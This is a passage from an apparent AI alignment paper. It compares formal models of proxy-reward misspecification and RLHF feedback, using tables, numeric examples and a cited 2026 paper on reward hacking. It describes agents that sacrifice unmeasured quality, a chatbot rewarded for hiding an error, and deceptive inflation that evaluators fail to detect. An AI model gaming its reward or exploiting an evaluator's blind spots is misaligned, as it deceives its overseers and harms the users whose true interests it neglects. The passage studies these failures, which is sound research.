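| Assumption dropped | Attribute and proxy results | Feedback results |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | A proxy that includes s2 can still lead to (5, −3) if it gets the tradeoff wrong. Without compactness or a Balance condition, a proxy may do no harm. If true rewards are related, a safe proxy may need less information. | If her own standard omits something, even the policy she would choose with full sight may be harmful. If returns are not sums of state rewards, more ambiguity may remain. |
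| Scarcity | If s2 uses no resources, the agent gains nothing by lowering it. If every frontier state is good, every tradeoff proxy leads to a good state. | The theorems still hold, but the agent may have no harmful exchange to make. |
| Lower bounds | With a bound of 0 on s2, the agent improves on a start at (0, 0). With no bound, s1 can grow forever and the state never converges. | The theorems still hold, but the possible loss changes. |
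| Belief | Not applicable. | If she knows the policy and reasons correctly, the average gap disappears. If observations are noisy, standard RLHF may not maximise the average apparent return. A learner with a badly wrong model of her belief may infer the wrong returns. |
| Data | A proxy with more information may be safe, but the information bound does not guarantee it. | With only 20 comparisons of (1, 1) and (5, −3), she picks (1, 1) more often about 15 per cent of the time, so the learner may get the order right by luck. |
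| Optimisation | An agent that stops at (2, 0) leaves true utility at −1.14. Under weak enough pressure, some crude proxies improve on the original behaviour. | A half-trained policy that ends at (−1, 3) is worse than the best one but shows neither failure. |

The attribute results therefore don't apply in some cases where the feedback results do. For example, Theorem 1 wouldn't apply to a platform where diversity and revenue don't compete, but the platform's users could still reward a chatbot for hiding an error.

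### A final state or a difference between policies

Theorem 1 predicts the state the agent ends up in. We can work out that s2 will be −3 from the constraint, the lower bound and the fact that the proxy omits s2, without knowing how much anyone values s2. Theorem 4.5 instead compares the learned policy with a truly optimal one. It implies that at least one kind of error has changed in the agent's favour, but it doesn't predict a particular state.

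Its labels are therefore a poor guide to the size of the harm. If s2 could not fall below 0, the agent trained by the first evaluator would end at (2, 0), where she judges it correctly. It would show overjustification relative to (1, 1), with a true loss of 0.40. With a lower bound of −3, it also shows deceptive inflation, and the loss is 19.36. Most of the difference comes from the lower bound, which does not appear in Theorem 4.5.

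Some models of neglected tasks also support only a weaker prediction than a final state at the lower bound. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) models an agent that divides a limited budget of effort between measured and unmeasured aspects of quality. The agent gives weight λ to the evaluation and 1 − λ to true quality, with λ between 0 and 1. The paper's Proposition 1 implies that the agent puts less effort than is ideal into the unmeasured aspects when neither the ideal nor the actual division is at a limit. The agent need not reduce that effort to the minimum.

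We can adapt this idea to the exponential example by letting the agent maximise −e^(−s1) − (1 − λ)e^(−s2):

| Weight on true utility (1 − λ) | Final state | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | (1.35, 0.65) | −0.78 |
| 10% | (2.15, −0.15) | −1.28 |
| 1% | (3.30, −1.30) | −3.72 |
| 0 | (5, −3) | −20.09 |

Even a weight of 1 per cent prevents most of the damage, because further losses in s2 become so severe as s2 falls. Theorem 1 excludes an agent with such a weight by assuming that the agent optimises only the proxy. The size of the predicted harm depends heavily on how well that assumption fits a trained system, which is an empirical question.

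### A wrong objective or a wrong inference

The evaluator in the combined example has the right objective but draws the wrong conclusion from what she sees. The resulting score rises only with s1, as it would if a written objective omitted s2. The agent therefore cannot distinguish the two cases, and neither could an engineer who inspected the learned reward.

Showing her the full outcome would help tell them apart. If she saw s2, she would go from slightly preferring (5, −3) to overwhelmingly preferring (1, 1). A formula without s2 would still give the same scores. The customers in the online shop experiment are a real example of the first kind, because their average rating of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback fell when they learned whether the product was suitable. If their ratings had stayed the same, the researchers would have had to consider whether the customers cared about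 suitability at all.

### The long run and the optimal policy

The two models also treat time differently. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell follow one world that the agent keeps changing, and their results concern the state that world approaches. Lang and colleagues consider runs of a fixed length and ask which policy scores best over them. More optimisation means running the agent for longer in the first model and training it more thoroughly in the second.

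Stopping early therefore means different things in the two models. In the attribute model, the evaluator has to switch the agent off while it is working, perhaps at (2, 0), before it starts to trade away s2. If she waits until (5, −3), changing the proxy does not by itself undo the damage. In the feedback model, she can go back to an earlier version of the policy. If training takes place in a simulation that resets after each run, she may be able to do this before the policy causes harm outside the simulation.

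Both kinds of stopping require the evaluator to notice the decline, and the first evaluator in the combined example would not notice it. Between (2, 0) and (5, −3), true utility falls from −1.14 to −20.09, while the apparent return rises from −1.14 to −1.01. If she followed Neth's advice to stop when things get worse, she would continue to the end. The evaluator who infers that s2 = 2 − s1 would see the decline as soon as s1 passed 1, provided that the agent wasted nothing.
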